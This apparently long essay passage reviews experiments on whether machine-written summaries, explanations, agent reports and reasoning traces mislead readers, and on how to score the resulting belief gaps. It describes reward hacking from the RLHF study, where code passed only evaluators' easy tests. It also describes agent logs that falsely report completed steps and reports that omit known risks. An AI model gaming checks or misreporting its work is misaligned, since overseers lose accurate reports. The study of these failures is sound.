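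UC San Diego's article *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that 70 people read either original reviews or model-written summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. After reading a summary, people said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent after an original review. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes a summary that calls a headlamp bright, versatile and perfect for camping. The summary leaves out the reviewer's complaints about a stiff headband and an awkward charging port, and the remark about taking off two stars.

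The researchers also asked how much people would pay. The summaries raised the amount by 4.5 percent, or about $2.25 on a $50 headset. The rise was statistically significant but looks small beside the change in purchases, so the choice of question again affects how serious the problem appears.

The first version of *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (July 2025) assumed from earlier psychology research that a change of tone would influence people, and left the reader study for future work. After a peer reviewer objected that this assumption was untested, Alessa and colleagues replied in September with the results above, which are included in the version in the December 2025 conference proceedings.

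In that reply they report a chi-squared statistic of 78 for the difference in purchases. If the two conditions were about equal in size, this implies nearly 700 decisions, or about ten per person. The test treats every decision as independent, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other because some people are keener to buy, so the test overstates the evidence. But even if the 700 decisions were equivalent to only a third as many independent ones, a difference of 32 points would be far too large to put down to chance.

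These summaries failed by Sparck Jones's standard, because people who read them made different decisions from people who read the source. The cause is less clear, because the summaries were both shorter and more positive than the reviews. A short text leaves out many small complaints, and people may agree to buy more readily when they have read less. To separate these effects, a third group could have read summaries of the same length that kept the reviewer's opinion. If 52 percent of that group had also chosen to buy, the change of tone would account for the whole difference. The same reviewer asked for a comparison with summaries written by people, and Alessa and colleagues accepted that they could not say whether these would have been better or worse.

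The experiment's result is best understood as a measure of how far a summary can move people from the decision the source would have led them to. It does not show that anybody made a bad choice. The purchases were hypothetical, and a reviewer may dislike a headset only because their ears are unusual.

### How often summaries change this much

Short reports of this experiment have introduced errors. According to the abstract in the proceedings, people are "32% more likely" to buy after reading a summary, and UC San Diego repeats the figure. The gap is actually 32 percentage points, which means people were about 60 percent more likely to buy. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* adds that the models hallucinated 60 percent of the time when asked about the products, but those questions were about news stories.

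A more serious problem is that the figure of 32 points comes from examples the researchers chose for their extreme changes of tone. According to their reply to the reviewers, every summary in the test had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. The July version shows that such changes were rare. Four models each summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every review and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The table gives percentages of all the reviews, and its third column combines two kinds of change that the paper lists separately.

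| Model | Any change of label | Neutral or negative to positive | Positive to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5 | 3.7 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5 | 3.8 | 21.2 |

Only about 4 percent of summaries made the kind of change that the readers saw. If each of those raised purchases by 32 points, the average increase across all the summaries would be about 1.3 points. The true figure is probably lower, because the researchers picked extreme examples.

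The most common change was in the opposite direction, from positive to neutral. Such summaries might put people off a product that its reviewer liked, but the reader experiment did not include any, so we can't conclude that model-written summaries generally make people buy more. The experiment shows that a large change of tone can have a large effect, which matters a lot for a report that thousands of people read, even if such changes are rare.

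The overall rate of change also depends on which models and texts the researchers included. It rose from 21.86 percent in July to 26.42 percent in December, entirely because of two models added at the reviewers' request. Those models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, changed the label of 46 and 42 percent of summaries of media interviews. Both were newer than the original four, so newer models were not safer by this measure, though none of the six was among the most capable of its time. UC San Diego describes the overall rate as the rate for reviews, but that figure averages reviews and interviews together. For reviews alone, the average over the six models is about 22 percent.

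### Reading the summary before or after the source

Online shoppers can often read both a summary and the reviews behind it, so a misleading summary's effect depends partly on whether the reviews correct it. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 278 people and four products from Amazon, which has shown AI summaries of customer reviews since 2023. The products were a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags.

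Participants imagined that a friend had asked them to buy each product. They first saw its picture and description, and then the AI summary and the customer reviews. The summary came before the reviews in half the design and after them in the other half. At each of the three stages, participants rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it, on five-point scales. The first rating was the baseline for measuring how much each new text changed a person's mind.

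The summary and the reviews could each be positive or negative, so for some products they disagreed. The researchers produced the opposite version of a real summary by reversing its judgements while keeping its structure. For example, the original summary of the camera praised its smooth menu system, and the negative version called the menus clunky.

People's ratings moved in the direction of the summary, and negative summaries moved them more than positive ones. The order mattered most. An AI summary had more influence when people read it before the reviews, whereas reviews had similar influence in either position. People formed their opinion from whichever text they read first, and only the reviews could change it afterwards.

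Wang and colleagues predicted that people would follow the AI summaries more than the reviews, both overall and when the two disagreed. The results supported neither prediction. When the summaries and reviews disagreed, people sided more with the reviews, which suggests that reading the source can undo much of the effect of a misleading summary.

However, the experiment may overstate the importance of order. People had to give a rating after the first text, and someone who has just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. Shoppers don't normally rate a product halfway through reading about it. The researchers could check this by asking some participants for a rating only at the end.

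Participants also rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even in some cases where the summaries had influenced them more. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely on summaries without realising it. That may be right, but a person could also know that a summary had changed her mind and still think the reviews were the better source. Either way, these ratings are a poor guide to influence, just as borrowers' ratings of the mortgage forms were a poor guide to understanding.

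The correction works only if people read the source, and a summary may give them less reason to do so. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that search engine users who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links below it. In a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com, AI summaries of hotel reviews increased purchases, and customers gave detailed reviews less attention and looked at more hotels instead. So an experiment that makes everyone read both texts will probably underestimate the harm a misleading summary does in ordinary use.

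Some summaries give people a false idea of the source. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Govers and others in which AI summaries of social media discussions made polarised ones seem balanced to readers. This effect is closer to a belief gap than a change in purchases is, because the tester can check how divided the discussion really was. Showing the true percentage of commenters who agreed with each side informed readers but also made them more likely to adopt the majority view.

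Other experiments have found little or no effect. In one, people estimated the prices of products with and without AI summaries. With summaries, their estimates were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they were not significantly faster. In a simulated purchase, people who felt positive about AI were less likely to buy when there was a summary, whereas Alessa and colleagues found the opposite among their participants. The two results are compatible, because only one of the experiments used summaries selected for a large change of tone. Together they suggest that a summary's effect depends on what it says about the product, and that there may be no general effect of AI summaries to measure.

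Most of these experiments rely on what people say they would buy. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* describes a field experiment that measured real sales instead, on an Asian website where the average car costs about $62,000. Over nine months, the researchers compared six kinds of review summary with a control group that saw none. The summaries differed in their framing and in whether a label gave their source. Looking at a car, consulting a dealer and buying are separate steps on the website, so the researchers can see at which stage a summary makes a difference. Real sales are a better guide to behaviour than stated intentions, but they do not show whether anyone was misled. A summary might increase sales because it hid a car's faults or because it helped people find the right car.

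### Measuring tone without readers

Computers can compare the tone of a summary with that of its source, so these studies need no participants and can be much larger. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) examined AI summaries of customer reviews for 905 hotels on TripAdvisor and reported a positive bias. In the July results of Alessa and colleagues, by contrast, models most often made positive product reviews neutral. Each hotel summary combined many reviews, while each product summary covered only one, so the direction of the change may well vary between websites.

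A study of this kind can show that a problem is widespread, which an experiment with 70 people and a few products cannot. But a difference in tone does not show that travellers believed anything false. They may expect a hotel website to be flattering and discount what they read, or they may ignore the summary and look at the photographs. Even if they think better of the hotel, they may book the room they would have booked anyway.

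A summary's tone is also a poor guide to which facts it leaves out. Suppose most guests loved a hotel but several found bedbugs. A glowing summary that mentions the bedbugs would score as too positive, although it includes what travellers need to know. A more restrained summary that omits the bedbugs could match the average tone of the reviews exactly.

Alessa and colleagues give an example in which the label changed but the message hardly did. A customer praises a Samsung tablet for its price, apps and speed, then complains about its storage and battery and finally returns it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral but its summary negative, which counts as a change of framing. Yet the summary mentions the good range of apps, lists the main complaints and ends with the return, so someone who read only the summary would still know that the customer returned the tablet and why.

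Mistakes by the labelling model add to the uncertainty. When Alessa and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's labels against the star ratings of 500 reviews, 92 percent matched. If the model made mistakes at this rate on both reviews and summaries, and the mistakes were unrelated, at least one of the two labels would be wrong in about 15 percent of cases, which is about the rate of change the July version reported for three of its four models. The real error is probably smaller, because the mistakes are probably related (a review that is hard to label tends to have a summary that is too) and because some customers give stars that don't match their words. The paper does not show how much smaller.

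This matters when developers use such scores to improve their summaries. In the July version, telling Llama-3-8B not to alter the sentiment of the text changed its rate from 14.5 to 15.2 percent on product reviews and from 21.9 to 21.0 percent on interviews. Making the model less likely to use negative words lowered the rate on product reviews to 13.6 percent, but more than doubled the share of summaries that concentrated on the beginning of a review. Only a test with readers could show whether that left people better or worse informed.

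Hotels would suit a reader experiment well because later guests provide a standard for checking what readers expect, as later diners did for Hsu and Tan. Researchers could collect a hotel's reviews up to a certain date, give one group of travellers an AI summary of them and another group the reviews themselves, and ask both groups what rating the next 50 guests would give. If only the summary's readers expected higher ratings than those guests gave, this would be evidence that the summary had misled people as well as flattered the hotel.

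## Experiments on messages that report a machine's state

A report on a machine's state may summarize a source that no person can interpret, unlike a hotel summary, whose underlying reviews anyone can read. The artificial agents that Andreas and colleagues studied each had a memory of 256 numbers and sent one another messages of 64 numbers. A person reading those numbers would learn very little about what an agent had seen. The battery record is an easier case because an engineer knows what every number in it means.

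A tester can still give one group of people a report on such a machine, but giving another group the full source would be pointless, so the tester needs another way to establish what readers should believe.

### Substitutes for the full source

One way to know what a good report should convey is to create the machine's state. An engineer who deliberately installs a battery with a voltage fault knows about the fault without reading anything from the machine. This helps less with a neural network's internal state, because researchers choose what text or pictures go into the network but not how it represents them.

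A tester can also compare readers' predictions with what the machine does. Operators who read the status line might predict that the robot will finish its next job, and the tester then sees whether it does. Behaviour is an objective standard, but people can predict it correctly for the wrong reasons, and a fault that appears once in a hundred jobs may not appear during the test.

The other substitute is an expert with more time or better access than the ordinary reader, such as an engineer who can take the battery apart. Experts make mistakes too, and much of what happens inside a large network is beyond anyone's expertise.

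### Messages between artificial drivers

Andreas and colleagues tested their translations in games whose state they knew. In two of the games, a speaker and a listener saw the same two colours or two bird photographs, and the listener had to work out from a message which one the speaker meant. The human messages came from existing collections of colour names and bird descriptions. In the third game, two cars that could not see each other had to reach their goals without colliding. Pairs of workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, played nearly 400 of these games and exchanged more than 2,000 messages. The researchers set aside 100 of the games for testing.

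The belief test gave a listener a translated message and two possible situations, and the listener had to pick the one the speaker had been in. For translations into English, a simple statistical model of a human listener made the choice. The model agreed with real people 83 percent of the time on colours and 77 percent on birds and driving.

The table compares the percentage of correct choices in the driving game when using the belief-based translator and when using a conventional one, which relies on how often people use a phrase. Guessing would score 50%.

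| Speaker and listener | Random phrase | Conventional | Belief-based | Same listener, own language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to artificial agent | 50 | 45 | 61 | 85 |
| Artificial agent to model of a person | 50 | 45 | 57 | 77 |

The belief-based translator also did best on colours and birds, in both directions. In the driving game it clearly beat the conventional translator, but it beat guessing only slightly when the listener stood for a person, and the researchers report no margins of error. The test covers only what the agent had observed, so a listener who correctly guessed where the car was might still not know where the agent would steer it next.

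To measure reward, the researchers replayed one person's recorded moves and messages and let an artificial driver respond to translations of the messages. The driver earned an average reward of 1.54 with the belief-based translator, 1.49 with the conventional one and 1.35 with random phrases. It completed 67 percent of games with either real translator and 64 percent with random phrases. Most of its success therefore did not depend on understanding the messages, which makes completion rate a poor measure of translation quality. The test only translated messages from people to machines, so it does not show whether a person would drive better after reading an agent's messages.

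### Accurate explanations that leave out race and gender

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, avoided the problem of an unreadable source by building a model that people could read. They wanted to test a common way of explaining a complicated model, which is to write a short set of rules that makes the same predictions. Researchers usually judge these rules by their fidelity, the share of cases in which they agree with the model.

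An explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be wrong about how the model works. Suppose two features of a person always have the same value, and the model uses one while the explanation uses the other. The explanation's predictions will always match the model's, but a reader will believe that the model relies on a feature it doesn't use. In practice, a postcode can partly stand in for race.

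The researchers first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted previous time in jail and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but not previous time in jail or missed court dates. Its predictions were 83 percent accurate. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

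| What the students saw | Fidelity (%) | Would deploy the model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The actual rules | 100 | 9.1 |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 98.9 | 10 |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3 | 70 |
| Explanation with jail and missed court dates only | 98.2 | 88 |

Each group had only about ten students, but differences of 60 points or more are unlikely to be due to chance. The students who saw the actual rules were a full-source group. Those whose explanation included race and gender were close to a corrected-report group, and their answers suggest that a neat set of rules was not enough by itself to reassure students. The comparison is not exact, because a program built each explanation from scratch and changed other rules too. All the students had been warned that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but the warning evidently did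 not protect them from being misled.

Lakkaraju and Bastani call an explanation misleading if it leads people to make the wrong decision about whether to trust the model. They took the correct decision from the group that saw the actual rules. This is close to Sparck Jones's standard for summaries. They designed two of the explanations to mislead, so the study shows how badly an accurate-looking explanation can mislead people, but not how often ordinary explanations do. In a small follow-up, six other students could ask for different explanations, such as how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model.

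### Predicting a model's answers

Few models are simple enough to show to a comparison group. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead compared people's predictions with the model's behaviour. In forward simulation, people predict what a model will answer for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's answer, then predict the model's answer to an edited version of the input.

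Hase and Bansal collected more than 2,100 predictions from 32 undergraduates about the answers of two models. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to estimate whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples of a model's answers and then predicted its answers for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. Three earlier studies had asked people to predict the same cases that the explanations covered, which could reveal the answer. Hase and Bansal also balanced the cases by whether the model was right, so students couldn't do well just by knowing the true answer.

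Before seeing explanations, the students predicted 63 percent of the answers correctly for film reviews and 71 percent for incomes. Only two of the five kinds of explanation tested clearly helped, each in one comparison. LIME, which lists the features that most influenced an answer, raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of 9. An explanation that showed the most similar known case raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, with a margin of 8.6. This is weak evidence that any of the explanations worked, because chance alone would produce about one significant result in the 20 overlapping comparisons, and practice could also have improved accuracy in the second round.

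The students' ratings of the explanations did not appear to predict how much the explanations helped. They gave some of their best ratings to a combination of several methods that did not clearly improve their predictions, so choosing a method by its ratings would have led to the wrong choice.

Researchers still use these tests. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) has people change a feature of a case until they expect the AI's prediction to change. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies counterfactual simulation to the reasons language models give for their answers.

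However, people can predict a model's decisions correctly without understanding how it works. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) compared people's predictions of an AI's decisions with their descriptions of its rule. Of 23 people who predicted at least 80 percent of the decisions correctly, only 12 described the rule correctly. Nine described a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. When the explanations were less accurate, 9 of the 17 people who described the rule correctly got fewer than 80 percent of their predictions right. The researchers caution that some descriptions were brief and that a single apt word could count as correct. Even so, an operator who correctly predicts that the robot will stop may not know why, so a tester interested in both should ask what the robot will do and why.

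### Checking a model's work against known answers

People often need to judge whether a machine has done a job properly, and they rarely have time to redo it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that trains a language model to produce outputs that people rate highly. They compared the judgements of people with limited time with answers from people who had no time limit.

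For one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens. They saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's argument for one of them. Three to five readers with no time limit had settled the correct answer. For the other task, ten students of computing or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. The researchers determined whether it was correct using an average of 34 tests per problem, written by people with no time limit. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

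| Task and training signal | Wrong judgements, before → after (%) | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general user preferences | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The training made people approve the outputs more often but barely made the outputs more correct. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after the training, which is worse than guessing. Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators made more errors after the training, so the change was not due to a few gullible people. They were not trying less hard either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the training and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

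A model trained on actual correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the training signal caused the problem. For programming, the researchers had noticed in a pilot study that people checked programs with two or three easy tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest ones. The model then produced programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed most of the full set. This result is not surprising. The second row is more worrying, because those preferences came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots, and developers widely use such data.

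The study had no group that read the passage and question without an argument, so it can't show whether the arguments made people worse at answering or merely failed to help them. The arguments also stand in for a passage rather than for anything inside the model, so the study is evidence more about machine-written messages in general than about reports of internal states.

### Reading an agent's account of its own work

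All of these experiments used systems that are now far out of date, the largest of which were models with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Much more capable AI agents now browse the web or write software for long periods and then report to the user what they did. Few experiments have yet tested what people believe or choose after reading such a report, and most of them are small.

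*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It reports three studies, each with 12 people, of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays a log of its steps. In the first study, the log for one food order listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two. In six attempts at a question about how much a family would save with aquarium passes, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of those three got the correct answer.

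In the second study, people returned to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They saw one of three summaries alongside the full log. The researchers already knew the right answers.

| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers (%) | Correct judgements of right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39 | 92 |
| Text with links to evidence | 52 | 83 |
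| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65 | 100 |

People failed to spot nearly half of the wrong answers. Those who accepted one often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The ranking of the three summaries is less certain, because each percentage in the middle column rests on only 23 judgements and each summary came with different tasks. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand and followed the log even where it was false, so even a faithful summary could repeat the log's errors.

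They then built a new interface around the checklist. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. Measuring only speed would have made the interface look successful. With 12 participants, the size of these effects is uncertain, but the rise in misplaced confidence is a good reason to record people's confidence as well as their choices.

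*When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports a similar mismatch, in which an agent's activity list showed a click on July 4th while the screenshot showed July 9th. Participants overlooked an error in five trials, and explained that because the agent had kept working, they expected it to correct the mistake later. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) tests belief more fully. People oversee a coding agent during three 15-minute tasks, then spend about 20 minutes answering questions about what happened. They can't send the agent new instructions while they answer.

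*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that used only AI readers. It covers 37 programming tasks and asks 4,799 questions about topics like failed attempts and remaining risks. A model answered 52.0 percent correctly from the agent's reports, 73.6 percent from everything displayed in the terminal, and 92.7 percent from the full record of the agent's work. In one case, the agent had discovered that changing a password could cause a server error on a user's other device, but readers could not have learned this from its reports.

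The full-source condition here requires reading the full record, which would exhaust most people, so a model may be the only practical reader for it. The agents answered 93.6 percent of the questions when asked directly, so the information was available to them when they wrote their reports. In a separate comparison, rewriting the reports from the full record at about the same length raised the score from 67 to 75 percent, so some of the loss was also avoidable without extra length. Just mentioning an omitted detail did not help, because the reader needed enough information to answer a question about it.

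### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can easily take this text as an account of how the model reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentence influenced a later one. The reference condition, which supplied the correct answers, was the model's own behaviour. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

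Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions about the reasoning of two models on school arithmetic problems. Each question had four options and a hint showing the start of the sentence the model wrote after the deletion. People chose correctly 29 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 50 percent, and spending longer on a question did not help. When at least half of them agreed on an answer, it was right only 40 percent of the time. They were right 38 percent of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 21 percent for Qwen3.

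This is strong evidence that people cannot identify cause and effect from the text, at least as the test defines them, but the definition is narrow. In one question, a model has written that each sprint is 60 metres, which is given in both the original problem and an earlier sentence. Deleting the earlier sentence changes nothing because the model can still get the number from the problem. The correct option is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model would have started a different sentence. A reader who picked the sentence containing the number would be wrong about what produced the next line but might still understand how the model solved the problem.

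*ReasoningFlow* (2026) supports the main finding with another measure. It compares the links between steps that the wording suggests with the causal links found by blocking a model's access to earlier steps. The causal links predicted the suggested links no better than choosing the nearest steps did.

Other studies test how well people understand the text itself. *ReTrace* (2025) asks readers to summarise a model's strategy, find the step at which it became confident, and estimate how much of the reasoning it spent on checking. A reader could answer these questions correctly from the text and still be wrong about the computation behind it. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) asks people to rate the reasoning on a five-point scale. This is an even less direct test of belief, since ratings matched understanding poorly in Hase and Bansal's work.

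### Descriptions of a network's activations

The messages closest to a genuine report of internal state are verbal descriptions of activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes one method for producing them, the natural language autoencoder. One model turns a set of activations into a description, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve information about the activations. But the descriptions also contain false claims about the text the network was processing, and these do not become rarer with training.

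Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that people will form true beliefs. The second model learns how the first one uses words, so a phrase that helps it recover the numbers may suggest something different to a person. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) also questions whether such descriptions convey information from inside the inspected model.

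There appears to be no published experiment in which people read a description of a network's activations and then answer questions about the network's state or choose what to do with it. Researchers could run part of such an experiment now, because they know what text they gave the network. They could show the description to one group but not another, ask both groups about the text, and count how many false beliefs the description added. If the description is about what the network will do next, researchers can only check readers' predictions by letting the network continue.

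## Choosing which decisions to test

A misleading report can pass or fail the test depending on which decision the experimenter asks readers to make. In the battery example, readers of the full record put the chance of failure at 0.30, readers of "battery charge is normal" put it at 0.05, and a failure costs 100 units. When a recall cost 20 units, the second group's regret was 10. Only the cost of a recall changes in the rows below.

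| Cost of a recall | Readers of the full record | Readers of the report | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Recall | Recall | 0 |
| 6 | Recall | Send out | 24 |
| 20 | Recall | Send out | 10 |
| 29 | Recall | Send out | 1 |
| 40 | Send out | Send out | 0 |

Misled operators think a recall is worthwhile if it costs less than 5, and fully informed operators think so if it costs less than 30. The report therefore changes what operators do only when the cost is between 5 and 30, and the regret is then 30 minus the cost. A tester who chose a recall cost of 2 or 40 would conclude that the report isn't misleading, although its readers are wrong by 25 percentage points in every row. This happens because a score based on one threshold cannot distinguish between two probabilities on the same side of it, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains.

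Which of two reports looks better can also depend on the threshold. In the example of 100 jobs, the screen about charge causes regret only if a recall costs less than 30, while the screen that groups faulty batteries with low ones causes regret only if a recall costs between 30 and 60. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a study of how people learn from AI assistance, applies to such cases the statistician David Blackwell's rule that no ranking of two sources of information holds for all purposes unless one is at least as good as the other for every possible decision. The paper recommends comparing the sources across the thresholds that matter in practice.

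### A belief score as an average of regrets

A tester who asks operators for a probability can calculate the regret at every threshold from that one answer, assuming the operators would act on the probability they give. To combine the results into a single number, the tester first divides all costs by the cost of a failure, so that a failure costs 1 and a recall costs t, which is also the decision threshold. Suppose the full record supports a failure probability of p, and the reader believes a lower probability, b.

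If t lies between b and p, the reader sends the robot out and expects, on the full evidence, to lose p. A recall would have cost t, so the regret is p − t. At any other threshold the regret is zero. If t is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the average regret is

∫ (p − t) dt, from b to p, = (p − b)² / 2

On a graph this is the area of a triangle, because the regret starts at p − b and falls steadily to zero. For the battery report it is 0.25²/2, or about 0.031, which is 3.1 units on the original scale. The same formula applies when readers overestimate the risk, but the regret then comes from needless recalls.

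So half the squared belief gap is the average regret over evenly spread thresholds. This connects belief measures to proper scoring rules, which score forecasts so that people get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. One example is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the battery fails, 0 if it does not). Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved that a single method of comparing forecasters covers all proper scoring rules and all simple choices between two actions. In the version that later authors use, every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of the losses at different thresholds, apart from some technical exceptions. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966.

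The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. Multiplying the regret at each threshold by 1/(t(1 − t)) instead gives a different total:

∫ (p − t) / (t(1 − t)) dt, from b to p, = p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b))

The right-hand side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0.32 nats for the battery report. The proper scoring rule that corresponds to this divergence is the logarithmic score. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checked the same relationship numerically for that score, and the two sides agreed to four decimal places. The weight grows without limit as thresholds approach 0 or 1, which is why one operator who assigns failure zero probability can make a group's average divergence infinite.

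Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing which decisions count. Suppose the record supports a probability of 0.30, but one report leaves readers at 0.05 and another leaves them at 0.55. Both groups are wrong by 25 points, so their squared gaps are equal, but their divergences are 0.32 and 0.13. The divergence is larger for the underestimate because it causes mistakes at lower thresholds, which carry more weight.

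Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, argues that the weight on a decision threshold should be the chance of facing that decision multiplied by what is at stake in it. In his example, a homeowner will pay much more for fire insurance if she puts the risk at 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000, so small probabilities deserve a lot of weight. But she will probably behave the same way whether the risk is one in a million or one in ten million, and the logarithmic score exaggerates that difference. Most decisions about rain, such as whether to cancel a picnic, depend on middling probabilities.

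A standard score chosen for convenience may give weight to decisions that nobody faces. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) cites Hand's finding about the AUC, a popular measure of how well a model separates cases from non-cases. For a model with accurate probabilities, the AUC is equivalent to averaging errors over a distribution of error penalties, and Hand considered that distribution undesirable. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes replacing the Brier score's equal weights with weights that reflect the decisions doctors make.

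The weights can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. The average regret is 10 if recalls in the warehouse cost between 10 and 30 units, with every cost in that range equally likely, and zero if they cost between 35 and 90. Spreading the weight evenly from 0 to 100 gives 3.1, but that range includes recalls that cost nearly as much as a failure, and such recalls may never occur.

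Levinstein's result also rests on the assumptions that people choose the best action for their beliefs, and that neither their beliefs nor their actions change the chance of the event. An operator who worries about the battery might drive the robot more gently and so make a failure less likely, which would break the second assumption.

If a tester doubts that operators can state a probability, the tester can instead give each operator a randomly chosen recall cost and ask whether she would recall the robot. This works because the loss at a given threshold depends on her belief only through the action she chooses. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) proves that such yes-or-no answers give an unbiased estimate of the full score. If the costs ranged evenly from 0 to 100 and operators acted on their beliefs, the average regret would approach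 3.1 units as more operators answered. The estimate would be noisy because three-quarters of the costs would fall outside the range from 5 to 30 and produce no regret.

### What the law counts as material

Courts and regulators also have to decide which errors matter, and they call a fact material if it matters to the decision at hand. The FTC presumes that claims about health, safety, cost or how well a product works are material. For other claims it may require evidence of materiality, such as a reliable survey of consumers or a higher price for products with the advertised feature. It treats materiality and injury as the same thing, because buyers who would have chosen differently without the deception were harmed.

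The U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976) set a different test for documents that ask shareholders for their votes. National Industries owned 34 percent of TSC and wanted to buy the rest in exchange for its own securities, including warrants to buy National's stock. The two companies told TSC's shareholders that an investment bank considered the offer fair, partly because it was worth substantially more than the market price of their shares. They did not mention a later letter in which the bank explained that it had valued the warrants at about $3.50 each, while their market price was $5.25. The offer was worth 22 percent more than TSC's common stock if the warrants were valued at their market price, but only 2 percent more if they were valued at $3.50.

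A lower court ruled without a trial that this omission was material, but the Supreme Court disagreed. The companies had argued that news of the offer had already pushed up TSC's share price. At prices from a month earlier, the offer was worth 14 percent more than the stock, even with the warrants valued at $3.50. The Court left a trial to decide whether shareholders would have been misled and whether the difference mattered.

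Under the Court's test, a missing fact is material if it is substantially likely that a reasonable shareholder would have thought it important to her vote. Nobody has to prove that the fact would have changed the vote. The Court rejected a weaker test, under which a fact was material if a shareholder "might" consider it important, because companies afraid of being sued could respond with "an avalanche of trivial information".

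For the battery line, the FTC's approach is close to checking whether typical operators have any regret. The Supreme Court's test is broader. If a recall costs 35 units, an operator who learns of the voltage fault should still send the robot out, because the chance of failure is only 0.30. But she would reasonably consider the fault important, since it brings her close to her threshold and would lead a colleague whose recalls cost slightly less to recall the robot. The broader test suits a report with many readers, because their costs will differ.

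The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, has a model instruction for juries to judge materiality by the circumstances at the time of the statement or omission. This rule also helps testers, because a tester who chooses decisions after a battery has failed is likely to pick the one that the failure made obvious. The law firm Proskauer reports that in 2011 the Supreme Court refused to make statistical significance the test of whether a drug company should have disclosed reports of harm. Similarly, a few voltage dips may be worth knowing about before there are enough to be statistically significant.

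### Ways to choose the decisions

The most natural decisions to test are the ones readers face. A tester could take them from the warehouse's records and weight each by its frequency and stakes, as Levinstein suggests. The average regret would then estimate the harm the report does in ordinary use. However, the records cover only past decisions and may include few of the rare ones that do the most damage.

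A tester who instead concentrates on the decisions with the highest stakes will detect a misleading report only if the precaution is expensive too. Suppose the robot is about to carry chemicals, so that a failure would cost 10,000 units and a recall still costs 20. The threshold is 0.002, so even an operator who puts the chance of failure at 0.05 will recall the robot. If a recall meant closing the warehouse and cost 1,000 units, the threshold would be 0.10. The misled operators would then send the robot out, with a regret of 2,000.

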